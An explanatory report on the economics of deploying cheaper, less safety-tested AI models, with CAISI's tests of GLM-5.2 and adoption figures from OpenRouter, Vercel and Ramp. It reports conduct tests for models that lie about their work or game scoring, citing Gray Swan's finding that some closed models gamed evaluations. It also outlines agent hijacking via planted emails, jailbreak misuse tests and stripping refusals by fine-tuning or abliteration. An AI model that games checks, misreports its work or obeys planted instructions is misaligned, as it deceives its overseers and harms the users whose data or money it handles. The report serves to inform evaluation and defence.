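# Why businesses and governments adopt cheaper AI models that have had less safety testing

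## What does it mean for an AI model to be cheap and little tested?

A less-evaluated AI model is one with fewer published safety tests, by its developer or by outsiders, than other models of similar capability. The term describes the public record, so a less-evaluated model is not necessarily unsafe. Some of the cheapest capable models are less evaluated, and businesses and public bodies still use them. Many come from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM).

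These are all large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text or computer code in response to a prompt. A model becomes an agent when someone gives it tools, such as a mailbox or a payment system, and lets it take several steps on its own. Testing matters more for agents because their mistakes can be actions, such as sending a payment to the wrong person.

### Who runs the model, and what it costs

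The developer trains the model. A host runs it on its own computers and sells access to it. The deployer is the business or public body that uses the model in a product or service, and the end user is the person who uses that product or service, often without knowing which model is behind it. One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic develops the Claude models and also hosts them, while a bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers is both host and deployer. Some deployers use a router, which is software that chooses which of several models handles each request.

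Hosts usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that is on average a little shorter than an English word. Prices are quoted in dollars per million tokens and are normally higher for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Agents read a great deal, since each new step sends the earlier ones through the model again. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body and part of the standards agency NIST, accounted for this when it capped each model's spending per test task. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a new input token counts as 25 percent of an output token and a repeated one as 2 percent. These weights were set for a testing budget and aren't actual prices, but they show why two models with the same price per token can cost different amounts per task, since one may write longer reasoning before it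 answers.

Price also depends on who may run the model. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that turn a prompt into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges release policies on a scale, from models that no outsider can use, to models the public can use through an app or through code, to models with downloadable weights, and finally to models whose training data and code are also public. People can use a closed model only through services its developer controls or licenses. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but most of their developers keep the training data and code private.

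Any company with enough computers can host an open-weight model, so the developer cannot keep the price high on its own. These models are free to download but cost money to run. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on rows of specialised data-centre chips. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, Sai Molige, who manages threat hunting at the security company Forescout, estimated, without a stated method, that Chinese models now cost 60 to 90 percent less to run. Developers can also save on training through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illicit distillation of two American models. This is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

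### Four kinds of test

A frontier model, meaning one near the limit of current ability, may get four kinds of safety test. A good result in one is only weak evidence that the model would do well in the others.

Dangerous-capability tests measure the most a model could do for someone who wants to misuse it. CAISI gave models 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. It used versions of the closed American models with their outer filters switched off to measure their full capability. A high score is not a failure in the ordinary sense, because people who repair software want a model that can find vulnerabilities.

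Misuse tests measure whether a model helps a user who wants something harmful. CAISI wrote 30 requests about offensive hacking, each with a plainly malicious purpose, and sent them to every model. It then sent them again inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks was most effective on each model. It also graded how much relevant detail the answers contained, since a model can comply without giving any useful information. A known weakness of refusal rates is that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations, where a user can shift the context gradually. Anthropic made this argument in a November 2026 paper, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. CAISI's results are consistent with it, since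 GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious questions but none of the ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit step by step.

In agent hijacking, also called prompt injection, an honest user's agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in data such as an e-mail or a document. CAISI tests for this by putting the model in a simulated office, planting attacks in synthetic mail, calendars and files, and measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve their aim. It used 31 attack texts from public sources. It also automated red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave), using a system that kept searching for attacks tailored to each model. The automated search is the harder test, and the more realistic one if an attacker has time to experiment.

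Conduct tests examine how a model behaves without an attacker prompting it, such as whether it lies about its work, gets round a restriction, or games a scoring system to avoid doing the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate tests for whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 combines an automated audit of the model's behaviour with monitoring of its use inside the company.

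Developers do most of this testing. Anthropic ran the majority of the Opus 5 tests in-house, with contributions from others, including the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body. A developer can examine material that nobody else has, including snapshots from mid-training and a version of the model without safeguards. But it also has a product to sell and largely decides what to publish.

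Outside evaluators, such as government institutes and research groups, don't share the developer's interest in the results, but they need access to the model. Open weights make that access easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. UK AISI also tested the model's hacking ability. Z.ai, the developer, had reported no results on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards. One of the better-known low-cost models therefore had a fair amount of published testing from two governments but little from its developer, though CAISI's assessment has no section on the model's own conduct.

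The deployer can test the model inside its own product, with its own tools, permissions and customers, which neither developers nor governments can do. Few deployers could judge whether a model helps with biological weapons, and few need to. But a firm that connects an agent to its mailbox has good reason to try hijacking the agent first. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists red-team testing among the duties of any organisation that runs the model itself.

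### Which safeguards come with a download

A model-level safeguard is a refusal or caution trained into the model itself. A system-level safeguard is a filter, monitor or access rule that whoever runs the model places around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, makes a similar distinction. It lists special training against harmful tasks and planted instructions as model-level measures, and limits on network access and a sandbox, a walled-off part of a computer in which the agent works, as product-level measures.

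Only model-level safeguards come with downloaded weights. The filter that screens prompts before they reach the model is a separate program on the host's computers, where the logs and the list of banned accounts are also kept. A deployer that runs the weights itself has to supply its own versions of these. Hosts of open-weight models may or may not add filters. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service or any other host's, and it warns that results there could differ, especially on security and safeguards.

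In its misuse and hijacking tests, CAISI left the American models' system-level safeguards on, as the public gets them, and ran the Chinese models without any added safeguards, as a self-hosting deployer would get them. This is a fair comparison of the products as supplied, but a weaker guide to differences in the models' training, since the safeguards may account for some of the gap in results.

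Even the safeguards that come with a downloaded model can be removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai co-wrote, concedes that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such tampering, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that fewer than 100 examples can reverse these techniques too. CAISI also mentions abliteration, which edits the model's weights to remove refusals. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data is more durable, because nobody can reactivate what the model never learned, but Tse and colleagues point out that a user can still supply the material through a search tool.

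Stripped safeguards matter less to an honest deployer than headlines suggest, because a firm that wants a polite assistant has no reason to remove its refusals, and the harm from removing them falls mostly on other people. But the same framework also describes how safeguards can be lost by accident. Fine-tuning, the further training with which a firm adapts a model to its own work, can weaken safety training even when the data are harmless. Repairs are also slower, because a downloaded copy keeps a flaw until its owner installs a new copy, whereas the host of a closed model can correct the flaw for every customer at once.

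### Untested, failed and dangerous

Arguments about cheap models tend to confuse three claims: that a model is untested, that it failed a test, and that it is dangerous in a given use. Calling a model untested means that there is no known record of testing, though the developer may have results it never published. A model fails a test when it scores below a threshold that somebody chose, under certain conditions. Whether it is dangerous in a given use depends on the whole arrangement, including what the model can access, who can send it text and who checks its work. Tse and colleagues make this last point about risk in general, arguing that a change in where and how people deploy a model can alter the risk considerably even if its capability stays the same.

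A town archive might use an untested open-weight model to sort scanned planning documents by street and year. The model runs on a machine with no internet connection and outputs only a folder name, and a clerk checks a sample each week. Nobody knows whether it would explain how to make a nerve agent, but this setup gives nobody a way to ask it. The worst likely outcome is a misplaced file. If the town later uses the same model, unchanged, to decide which residents' complaints an official reads, its errors begin to hurt people.

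Failed tests need the same care, because a failure can matter for one use and not for another. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, which is a serious public safety concern but doesn't affect the archive. Extensively tested models can also have poor results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Closed models sometimes behave worse than open-weight ones, too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes tests by the startup Gray Swan in which two closed models gamed the scoring more often than the open-weight models did.

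A lack of testing can still be harmful. A developer that publishes many tests will publish some bad results, while one that publishes none will appear to have no problems, so the absence of bad news about an untested model is very weak evidence in its favour. Whether the missing tests matter depends on what the model is used for.

### A refund assistant

A hypothetical firm has an AI assistant that reads customers' email and can issue refunds. The assistant handles 100,000 tasks a month and can run on a premium model at $0.50 a task or a cheap one at $0.05.

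| | Premium model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Tasks per month | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Monthly bill | $50,000 | $5,000 |

All the figures are made up, though a 90 percent discount matches the top of the range that Molige gave ITPro. They would fit a task in which the model reads 60,000 tokens and writes 8,000. At $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the reading costs $0.30 and the writing $0.20. The cheap model's rates are a tenth of these. The firm would save $45,000 a month, or $540,000 a year, as long as the cheap model uses no more tokens for the same work.

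Unlike the archive's sorter, the assistant can receive messages from strangers and spend money. Hijacking tests matter most because anyone with the firm's address can send a message with hidden instructions to refund an order that never existed. Conduct tests matter too, because an assistant might tell a customer that a refund has gone out when it has not. Its skill at attacking web browsers hardly matters here. With either model, the firm can add its own system-level safeguards, such as a cap on refund size or a rule that an employee must approve any refund above $100.

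## How far have deployers moved to cheaper models?

Published estimates of the move to cheaper models run from 6 percent to more than 70 percent, largely because they count different things. If the firm with the refund assistant switches to the cheap model, the switch may appear in several sets of figures or in none. If the firm buys the model through an online marketplace, the tokens it uses are added to that marketplace's statistics. If it pays with a company card, it may add one firm to a count of businesses. If it downloads the weights, it adds one download, and after that nobody outside the firm can count how much work the model does.

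The most quoted figures come from three American companies. OpenRouter runs a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. Quartz, citing a CNBC report, gives OpenRouter's numbers for US companies. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, tracks what its customers spend on AI. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports Ramp's results for July. Hugging Face counts downloads from its model-sharing site. *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026) cites Hugging Face's study of March 2026.

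| Data from | What it counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Share of US companies' tokens going to Chinese models | 4.5% (first half of 2025) | Over 30% every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46% |
| Ramp | Share of AI-buying businesses that pay for a model-serving platform | 4.5% (January 2026) | 6.1% (July 2026) |
| Hugging Face | Share of downloads going to Chinese open-weight models | None given | 41% (March 2026) |

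### Tokens on OpenRouter

The 46 percent peak was soon out of date. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-July Chinese models were handling a record 58 percent of American firms' tokens on OpenRouter. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate of 63 percent for the first week of July. Since 58 percent could not be a record after a week at 63, the two figures probably average over different periods. Both also cover the same platform, so neither independently confirms the other.

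*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives a longer history. It analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens, which included the time, model and length of each request but not its text. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13 percent of weekly tokens over the thirteen months to November 2025, rising from as little as 1.2 percent to nearly 30 percent in some weeks. These shares include customers worldwide, and more than half of OpenRouter's usage came from outside the United States. The study assigned customers to countries by billing address. If OpenRouter identifies "US companies" in the same way, an American firm's office in India counts as American whenever headquarters pays the bill.

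In October 2026, the size of the Chinese lead on OpenRouter depended heavily on whether usage was measured in requests or tokens. In the week of 5 to 11 October, Chinese models received about 48 percent of requests, against 40.3 percent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese models accounted for 86.74 trillion of that week's 172 trillion tokens, more than four times the 18.97 trillion for American models.

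Longer requests from agents may explain some of this. The Chinese and American totals don't account for 66 trillion tokens, more than a third of the week's traffic. The totals may cover only the highest-ranked models, in which case the true ratio could be quite different.

The Chinese share seems to have kept growing. Around the end of November, the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* put it at about two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic, with one DeepSeek model alone processing 100 trillion tokens in a week. Some usage on the platform is free. Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings* reports that the third most used model in the week of 19 to 25 October was a free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash, with 13.7 trillion tokens. Developers can try a free model on a whim, so its token count is poor evidence of what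 businesses rely on.

Press reports often give a percentage without saying what it is a share of. For February 2026, Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, puts the Chinese share at 61 percent, while Global Times, citing CNBC, puts it at 6 to 13 percent. The figure of over 30 percent in the table covers only US companies. These figures can't all be shares of the same traffic. An OpenRouter percentage is hard to use without knowing which models and customers it covers, and whether it counts tokens or requests.

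OpenRouter's figures probably overstate Chinese models' share of overall business use. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz points out that its rankings exclude traffic on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own services. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it from Anthropic and has little need of a marketplace like OpenRouter, while a developer who wants to compare prices has good reason to use one. Nobody has published the data needed to say how large the overstatement is.

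### The same shift in dollars

Suppose the refund firm sends half of its 100,000 monthly tasks to the cheap model and keeps the rest on the premium one. The cheap half costs $2,500 and the premium half $25,000. The cheap model then handles 50 percent of the tasks but accounts for 9 percent of the spending, so a model with a small share of spending can still have a large share of use.

Vercel, a company that helps developers build and run applications, publishes both shares for AI Gateway, its service for reaching many models through one connection. The April to July figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* relays the August figures, and Banyan Hill's investor newsletter,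 *Chart of the Week*, relays the September figures.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | Over 71% | About 23% |

Until June, open-weight models gained volume but almost no revenue. Their share of spending rose in July, so it is no longer true that customers spend almost nothing on them. Vercel attributes the whole rise to the newest models from Moonshot and Z.ai, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Open-weight models can be much cheaper than Claude, but their prices vary widely.

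Vercel values every request at the published list price, so the spending column doesn't show what customers paid after discounts. Both columns count as open-weight only the models that four developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) serve themselves on the gateway. If a customer buys a DeepSeek model from an American host, those tokens aren't counted, which makes the shares too low. Vercel also revises earlier months. It first published 11 percent of tokens for April, and TechCentral.ie gives 13 percent.

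OpenRouter shows a similar gap between volume and spending. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) multiplied each developer's tokens by its average price and found in April that Anthropic had 12.3 percent of the tokens and 46.3 percent of the spending. Alibaba's Qwen had 12.7 percent of the tokens but only 4.6 percent of the spending. This is an outsider's estimate, but the gap is too wide to be explained by modest errors in price. Nolan cites a report that DeepSeek itself took in only about $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, a figure that excludes what other hosts earned by serving its models.

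Usage of cheap models can also grow without expensive ones losing sales. On Vercel's gateway, tokens grew by 59 percent in July and spending by 37 percent, and Anthropic still received 65 percent of the money. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told readers of the company's index that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some customers who moved to cheaper models stayed with American developers. GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family, accounted for 85 percent of the volume that OpenAI gained on the gateway in July. In August, nine in ten teams that had been using Anthropic's expensive Claude Fable 5 cut back, and more of them switched to Opus 5, at about half the price per token, than to any other model. Opus 5 is not obviously less evaluated, given the long system card that Anthropic published for it. None of these measures sorts models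 by how much testing they have had. Chinese origin and open weights are only rough substitutes, since GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, has been tested by two governments.

### Counting firms instead of tokens

Ramp's 6.1 percent and Vercel's 71 percent can both be right. Ramp counts each business once, however many tokens it buys, while a minority of heavy users can produce most of the volume on a gateway like Vercel's. Vercel's own figures fit this explanation. In June, open-weight models processed 29 percent of its tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers had one in production.

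More recent data show the same pattern. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*, which covers Vercel's index for November, reports that the four paid models used by the most teams were all Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 was used by 26 percent of teams and Haiku 5.5 by 22 percent. A month earlier, open-weight models were already processing most of the tokens. Many teams use several models, so the groups using each model overlap.

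Ramp's measure can be too high or too low. It counts payments to model-serving platforms, which offer open-weight models from many countries, so it includes firms that may never use a Chinese model. It misses firms that download a model and run it on computers they already own. The index also covers only Ramp's customers, who may differ from businesses in general. Still, it is the best of these sources on how many firms have moved to cheaper models, and it shows a modest increase of 1.6 percentage points in six months.

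Andreessen Horowitz found that 80 percent of developers using open-source tools build with Chinese models, according to eWeek. This figure doesn't include the many businesses that buy ChatGPT or Claude.

### Downloads and private use

Hugging Face's 41 percent is the hardest of the figures to interpret because it counts downloads. A download may be a student's experiment, a researcher's test or the start of a product with a million customers, and many downloaded models never reach a product. Automated systems can download the same file repeatedly, while a firm can download it once and run it for years. The figure is better evidence of which models developers want to try than of which ones deployers use.

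The largest gap in the public figures is private use. When a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, no tokens pass through OpenRouter or Vercel, and the costs look like ordinary spending on computers. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Sataua that running a model locally reassures companies that want to keep their data to themselves. If he is right, the public figures may be least complete for work where a leak would do the most harm.

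The country where a model was developed is also a poor guide to where it runs. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* notes that an American cloud company may serve a model developed in China, and that another company may customise it for a business. More than 40 providers sell the same DeepSeek model through OpenRouter alone, according to DonanımHaber. A high share of tokens for Chinese models therefore doesn't mean that the same share of customers' data goes to China.

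### Firms that have disclosed their use

Few companies have said publicly that they use Chinese models. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, has said that the company relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called "very good" and "fast and cheap". But in later reports, Sataua describes Airbnb as experimenting with Chinese models, and eWeek's *Why More Businesses Are Choosing Cheaper Chinese AI Models* (2026) says that the company "previously used" Qwen.

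Andy Fang, technology chief at the food-delivery company DoorDash, said that a Moonshot model offered better quality at a lower cost. eWeek reports that DoorDash executives have stressed the savings on less complex tasks. DoorDash has also announced an experimental tool that lets customers order through an AI agent, but Sataua doesn't say which model runs it. In these reports, neither company gives figures for how much of its work goes to Chinese models.

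Other firms have been more specific about the task:

- Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen to build an in-house model for document review, which it had previously done with Claude.
- Harvey, a legal technology company, trained its Tenet model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K3 for complex legal work.
- Cursor used Kimi in building Composer 2, its coding agent.

The start-up Lindy went further and moved all of its Claude traffic to DeepSeek. eWeek lists coding help, customer support and internal automation as the usual work for low-cost models. Most of these cases fit that description, except the legal work, which is not routine. A model can also spread unnoticed, since programmers who choose Cursor's Composer 2 may not know that it is derived from Kimi.

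Such announcements are a poor sample, because companies that save money have more reason to publicise it than companies that tried a cheap model and went back. Some firms never switched. Jon Gordner, who runs the coding start-up Comment.io, told NPR that he stays with Anthropic and OpenAI because accuracy and speed of development matter more to him than short-term savings. Atalan warns against describing the trend as a wholesale migration, since a company can easily use an open-weight model for one task and Claude for another.

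### Sensitive work

There is strong evidence of a large shift in volume to cheaper models on OpenRouter and Vercel. Spending on Vercel has also shifted towards them, but by less. None of these sources shows how many hospitals, banks or public bodies use the models, or what they use them for.

OpenRouter's study comes closest to describing what the models are used for. It used an automatic classifier to sort about 0.25 percent of prompts by subject, such as programming or translation. A question about a drug dose would therefore fall into the same category whether it came from a nursing student or from software on a hospital ward.

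Vercel groups traffic by type of product and concludes from spending that high-risk work stays with the most advanced models. In June, Anthropic received at least 72 percent of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, where mistakes have serious consequences. But as the refund firm's bill showed, a premium model can account for most of the spending while a cheap one does half the work. In July, DeepSeek ran nearly a third of the coding tokens on the gateway, even though Anthropic collected more than four-fifths of the coding dollars. The published shares don't show how much of DeepSeek's coding work was trivial and how much, if any, went into payment systems.

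Quartz reports that LaunchLemonade, which runs an AI agent platform for regulated industries, told CNBC that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had become one of its five most used models. This is a small piece of evidence that organizations with legal duties about how they handle data or money are using such models, but it doesn't show whether they use them for minor tasks like drafting newsletters or for consequential ones like deciding claims.

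## Why does a lower price outweigh missing safety tests?

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with about 25 employees, sells an AI assistant that writes email and manages calendars. In the first half of 2026, it paid Anthropic more than it paid its staff. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told NPR that DeepSeek V4 was ten times cheaper, which made switching "a very, very simple business decision" (*American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*).

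Crivello said that all of Lindy's traffic had moved, but Škvorc writes in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, on the company's engineering blog, that Lindy moved most of the traffic for which it picks the model. According to the post, Claude Sonnet still runs when a user selects it or a task needs a stronger model. Costs on the migrated traffic fell by about 90 percent.

Lindy tested extensively before it switched. Its engineers replayed real tasks on several candidate models, tuned their prompts, tried DeepSeek on a small group that included their own colleagues, and watched for weeks to see whether customers used the product less. An earlier candidate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, passed the replayed tasks but failed with real users, one of whom said the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery overnight. Škvorc says this process made the move "safe", meaning that the product did not get worse.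 He doesn't mention testing whether the assistant could be hijacked, although it handles other people's messages. Lindy may have run such tests without writing about them.

### The switching rule

A deployer that considers only its own interests will switch when

S > Q + n × L

where S is the monthly saving, Q is the value of the quality it loses, n is the number of extra incidents it expects each month, and L is its own loss per incident.

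For the refund assistant, the saving S is $45,000 a month, or 45 cents a task. If each bad reply costs $10 of an employee's time, an extra 4.5 percent of tasks going wrong would cancel the saving. A firm would notice that many mistakes within days, so it gives Q most of its attention.

Suppose the cheap model does the work just as well, so Q is zero, and each incident costs the firm $9,000 and its customers $36,000. An incident might be a planted email that gets the assistant to send customers' details to a thief.

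| Extra incidents a month | Firm's gain from switching | Customers' loss | Net result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $45,000 | $0 | $45,000 |
| 1 | $36,000 | $36,000 | $0 |
| 3 | $18,000 | $108,000 | –$90,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $180,000 | –$180,000 |

The firm gains from switching if the switch causes fewer than five extra incidents a month. When harm to other people is counted too, switching is worthwhile only below one extra incident a month. Between one and five, the firm has a good business reason to switch even though the harm to other people is greater than the firm's gain.

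The firm also needs an estimate of n. For hijacking, n is roughly the number of attacks in a month multiplied by the difference between the two models' attack success rates. If 50 planted messages arrive and the cheaper model follows 10 percentage points more of them, n is five. Published hijacking tests give at least a rough idea of the success rates. Without them, the firm can run a trial, but it would have to be large, because five incidents in 100,000 tasks is only one in 20,000. A standard rule of thumb is that if a trial of N tasks has no incidents, the true rate is below 3/N with 95 percent confidence. The firm would therefore need 60,000 clean tasks to rule out five incidents a month, and 300,000, or three months of its entire traffic, to rule out one. These figures hold only if attackers behave the same way during the trial as afterwards.

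Meanwhile, the AI bill arrives every month and is exact to the cent. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on a podcast quoted by NPR that the company had essentially used up its annual AI budget in one quarter. A manager under such pressure knows S precisely but has no figure for n, and leaving n out of the calculation has the same effect as assuming it is zero.

### How large the saving is

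*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the prices of 152 models on OpenRouter. It measured ability with a composite of benchmark scores and found that open-weight models cost 87 percent less per token than closed models with the same score. The 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, put the discount at about 90 percent.

The price gap depends on which two models a buyer compares. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists OpenRouter's prices on 19 June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the same as the refund firm's premium model. GLM-5.2 cost $1.20 and $4.10, so the same refund task would cost about 10.5 cents instead of 50. The firm would save $39,500 a month, and its limit would fall from five extra incidents to a little over four. A model from the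 French company Mistral, at $0.50 and $1.50, would do the task for about 4 cents.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the cost of whole tasks in its hacking tests, at the developers' advertised prices. The first two rows below cover tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. The other two give the cost of one long attack on a simulated company network, limited to 100 million tokens.

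| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 98% |
| Single task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 60% |
| Network attack | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 99% |
| Network attack | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 46% |

The two single-task rows are the fairer comparison because the models did the same work. In the network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro's tokens cost very little, but it got less far than Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed from the ones shown here.

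The saving from choosing a cheaper model may keep growing. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of the cheapest class of models halves about every 1.1 years, while the price of flagship models shows no steady decline. Flagship models also improve, so their buyers get more for the same money, but a deployer gains little from that improvement if a cheap model already does the task well.

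### Quality that buyers cannot see

The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, using second-hand cars as an example. Sellers know which cars are bad, but buyers can't tell, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then won't sell at that price, and the average car on the market gets worse.

Like the seller of a good used car, a developer that spends money making its model resistant to hijacking can't charge more for it if buyers can't see the difference. A rival that skipped the work can charge less.

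The comparison is imperfect because Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, whereas the developer of an untested model may know as little about its weaknesses as the buyer does. Outsiders can also test an open-weight model and publish the results for free, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The buyer still has to find the report and work out what an attack success rate means for its own mailbox. Buyers of a model like GLM-5.2 lack safety information partly because they don't look for it.

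Hosting companies make a model's quality harder to judge. Škvorc reports that the same model scored differently depending on which company served it. His best guess is that some hosts ran quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save computing power, or had faults in their software. So a good test result for the weights the developer released may not hold for the service a deployer buys.

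### Harm that falls on other people

The $36,000 that customers lose in each incident is an externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on outsiders. Because the firm doesn't bear this cost, it is willing to pay for less testing.

Suppose the firm thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the cheap model causes no extra incidents and a 20 percent chance that it causes ten a month. The average of two would cost the firm $18,000, less than the $45,000 it saves, so it switches. If a reliable test showed that the model causes ten, the firm would keep the premium model, because the incidents would cost it $90,000, which is $45,000 more than it saves. The test is therefore worth 20 percent of that $45,000, or $9,000 a month, to the firm. To customers, it is worth 20 percent of the $360,000 that ten incidents would cost them, or $72,000 a month. If the test costs $20,000 a month, the firm won't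 buy it, even though the firm and its customers together would be $61,000 a month better off with it.

Liability rules could make the firm pay for more of its customers' losses, which would raise L and bring its limit closer to one. They would do less about harm that doesn't pass through the firm. If a criminal downloads the same open-weight model and uses it to write malicious software, the refund firm loses nothing, so it has no reason to count that harm when choosing a model.

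The same problem can be worse for public bodies. Lindy watched whether customers left after the switch. A town that uses a cheap model to decide which complaints an official reads can't rely on that signal, because residents who are treated poorly can't take their complaints to another town hall.

### Who pays for the tests

Testing is a fixed cost, so a developer pays the same amount whether it sells a million tokens or a trillion. If a testing programme costs $1 million, a developer that earns $2 per million tokens has to sell 500 billion tokens to recover the money, while one that earns 10 cents per million has to sell 10 trillion.

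This is a real obstacle for a small developer, but probably not for the largest low-cost developers. A single DeepSeek model processed 100 trillion tokens in one week on OpenRouter alone, as the previous section described. $1 million spread over that week's tokens comes to one cent per million tokens.

The greater difficulty is recovering the cost of testing, because a host that contributed nothing to the tests can sell the same open-weight model. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025, and 14 open-weight models had at least ten hosts each. These hosts compete on price. Weighted by use, they changed the price of an open-weight model in 10.5 percent of weekly observations, compared with 0.9 percent for closed models. A developer that added the cost of testing to its own price would lose customers to hosts that didn't.

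Closed developers avoid this problem because they control who sells the model, but they also face pressure to cut prices. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in June that OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts and expected Anthropic to make similar ones. Lower margins could reduce their testing too, though the article gives no sign that this had happened.

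### How strongly buyers respond to price

Price elasticity is the percentage by which demand changes when the price rises by 1 percent. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at about –1.1, so a host that cuts its price by 10 percent can expect to sell roughly 11 percent more tokens. They compared hosts that sell the same open-weight model, so model quality is constant, but the estimate doesn't measure how many customers would leave Claude for DeepSeek. Some of the change in demand may also come from OpenRouter's software, which can select a host for the customer.

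Evidence on choices between different models is weaker. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's monthly tokens even though they cost six times as much as open models on average. Aubakirova and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's price and its use, and concluded that even drastic price differences don't fully shift demand. But expensive models also tend to be better, so their quality may hide the effect of price in the data. Both studies also predate the large shift to Chinese models in 2026.

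New models don't always take work from other developers' models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other developers' models barely changed. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add to total use. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* summarises this research as showing that demand for a new model rarely comes from another developer's customers. Some of the growth in the use of cheap models is therefore probably work that nobody would have paid premium prices for. For that work, the alternative to a little-tested model may be no AI at all, in which case S in the switching rule is the whole value of getting the work done.

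Lindy switched from Claude to Deepseek. The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek* reports that Lindy's founder, Flo Crivello, would return if Anthropic charged less. According to Hindustan Times, the founder of Detail, a start-up that finds software bugs, moved 90 percent of its workload from Claude and Gemini to GLM and custom models.

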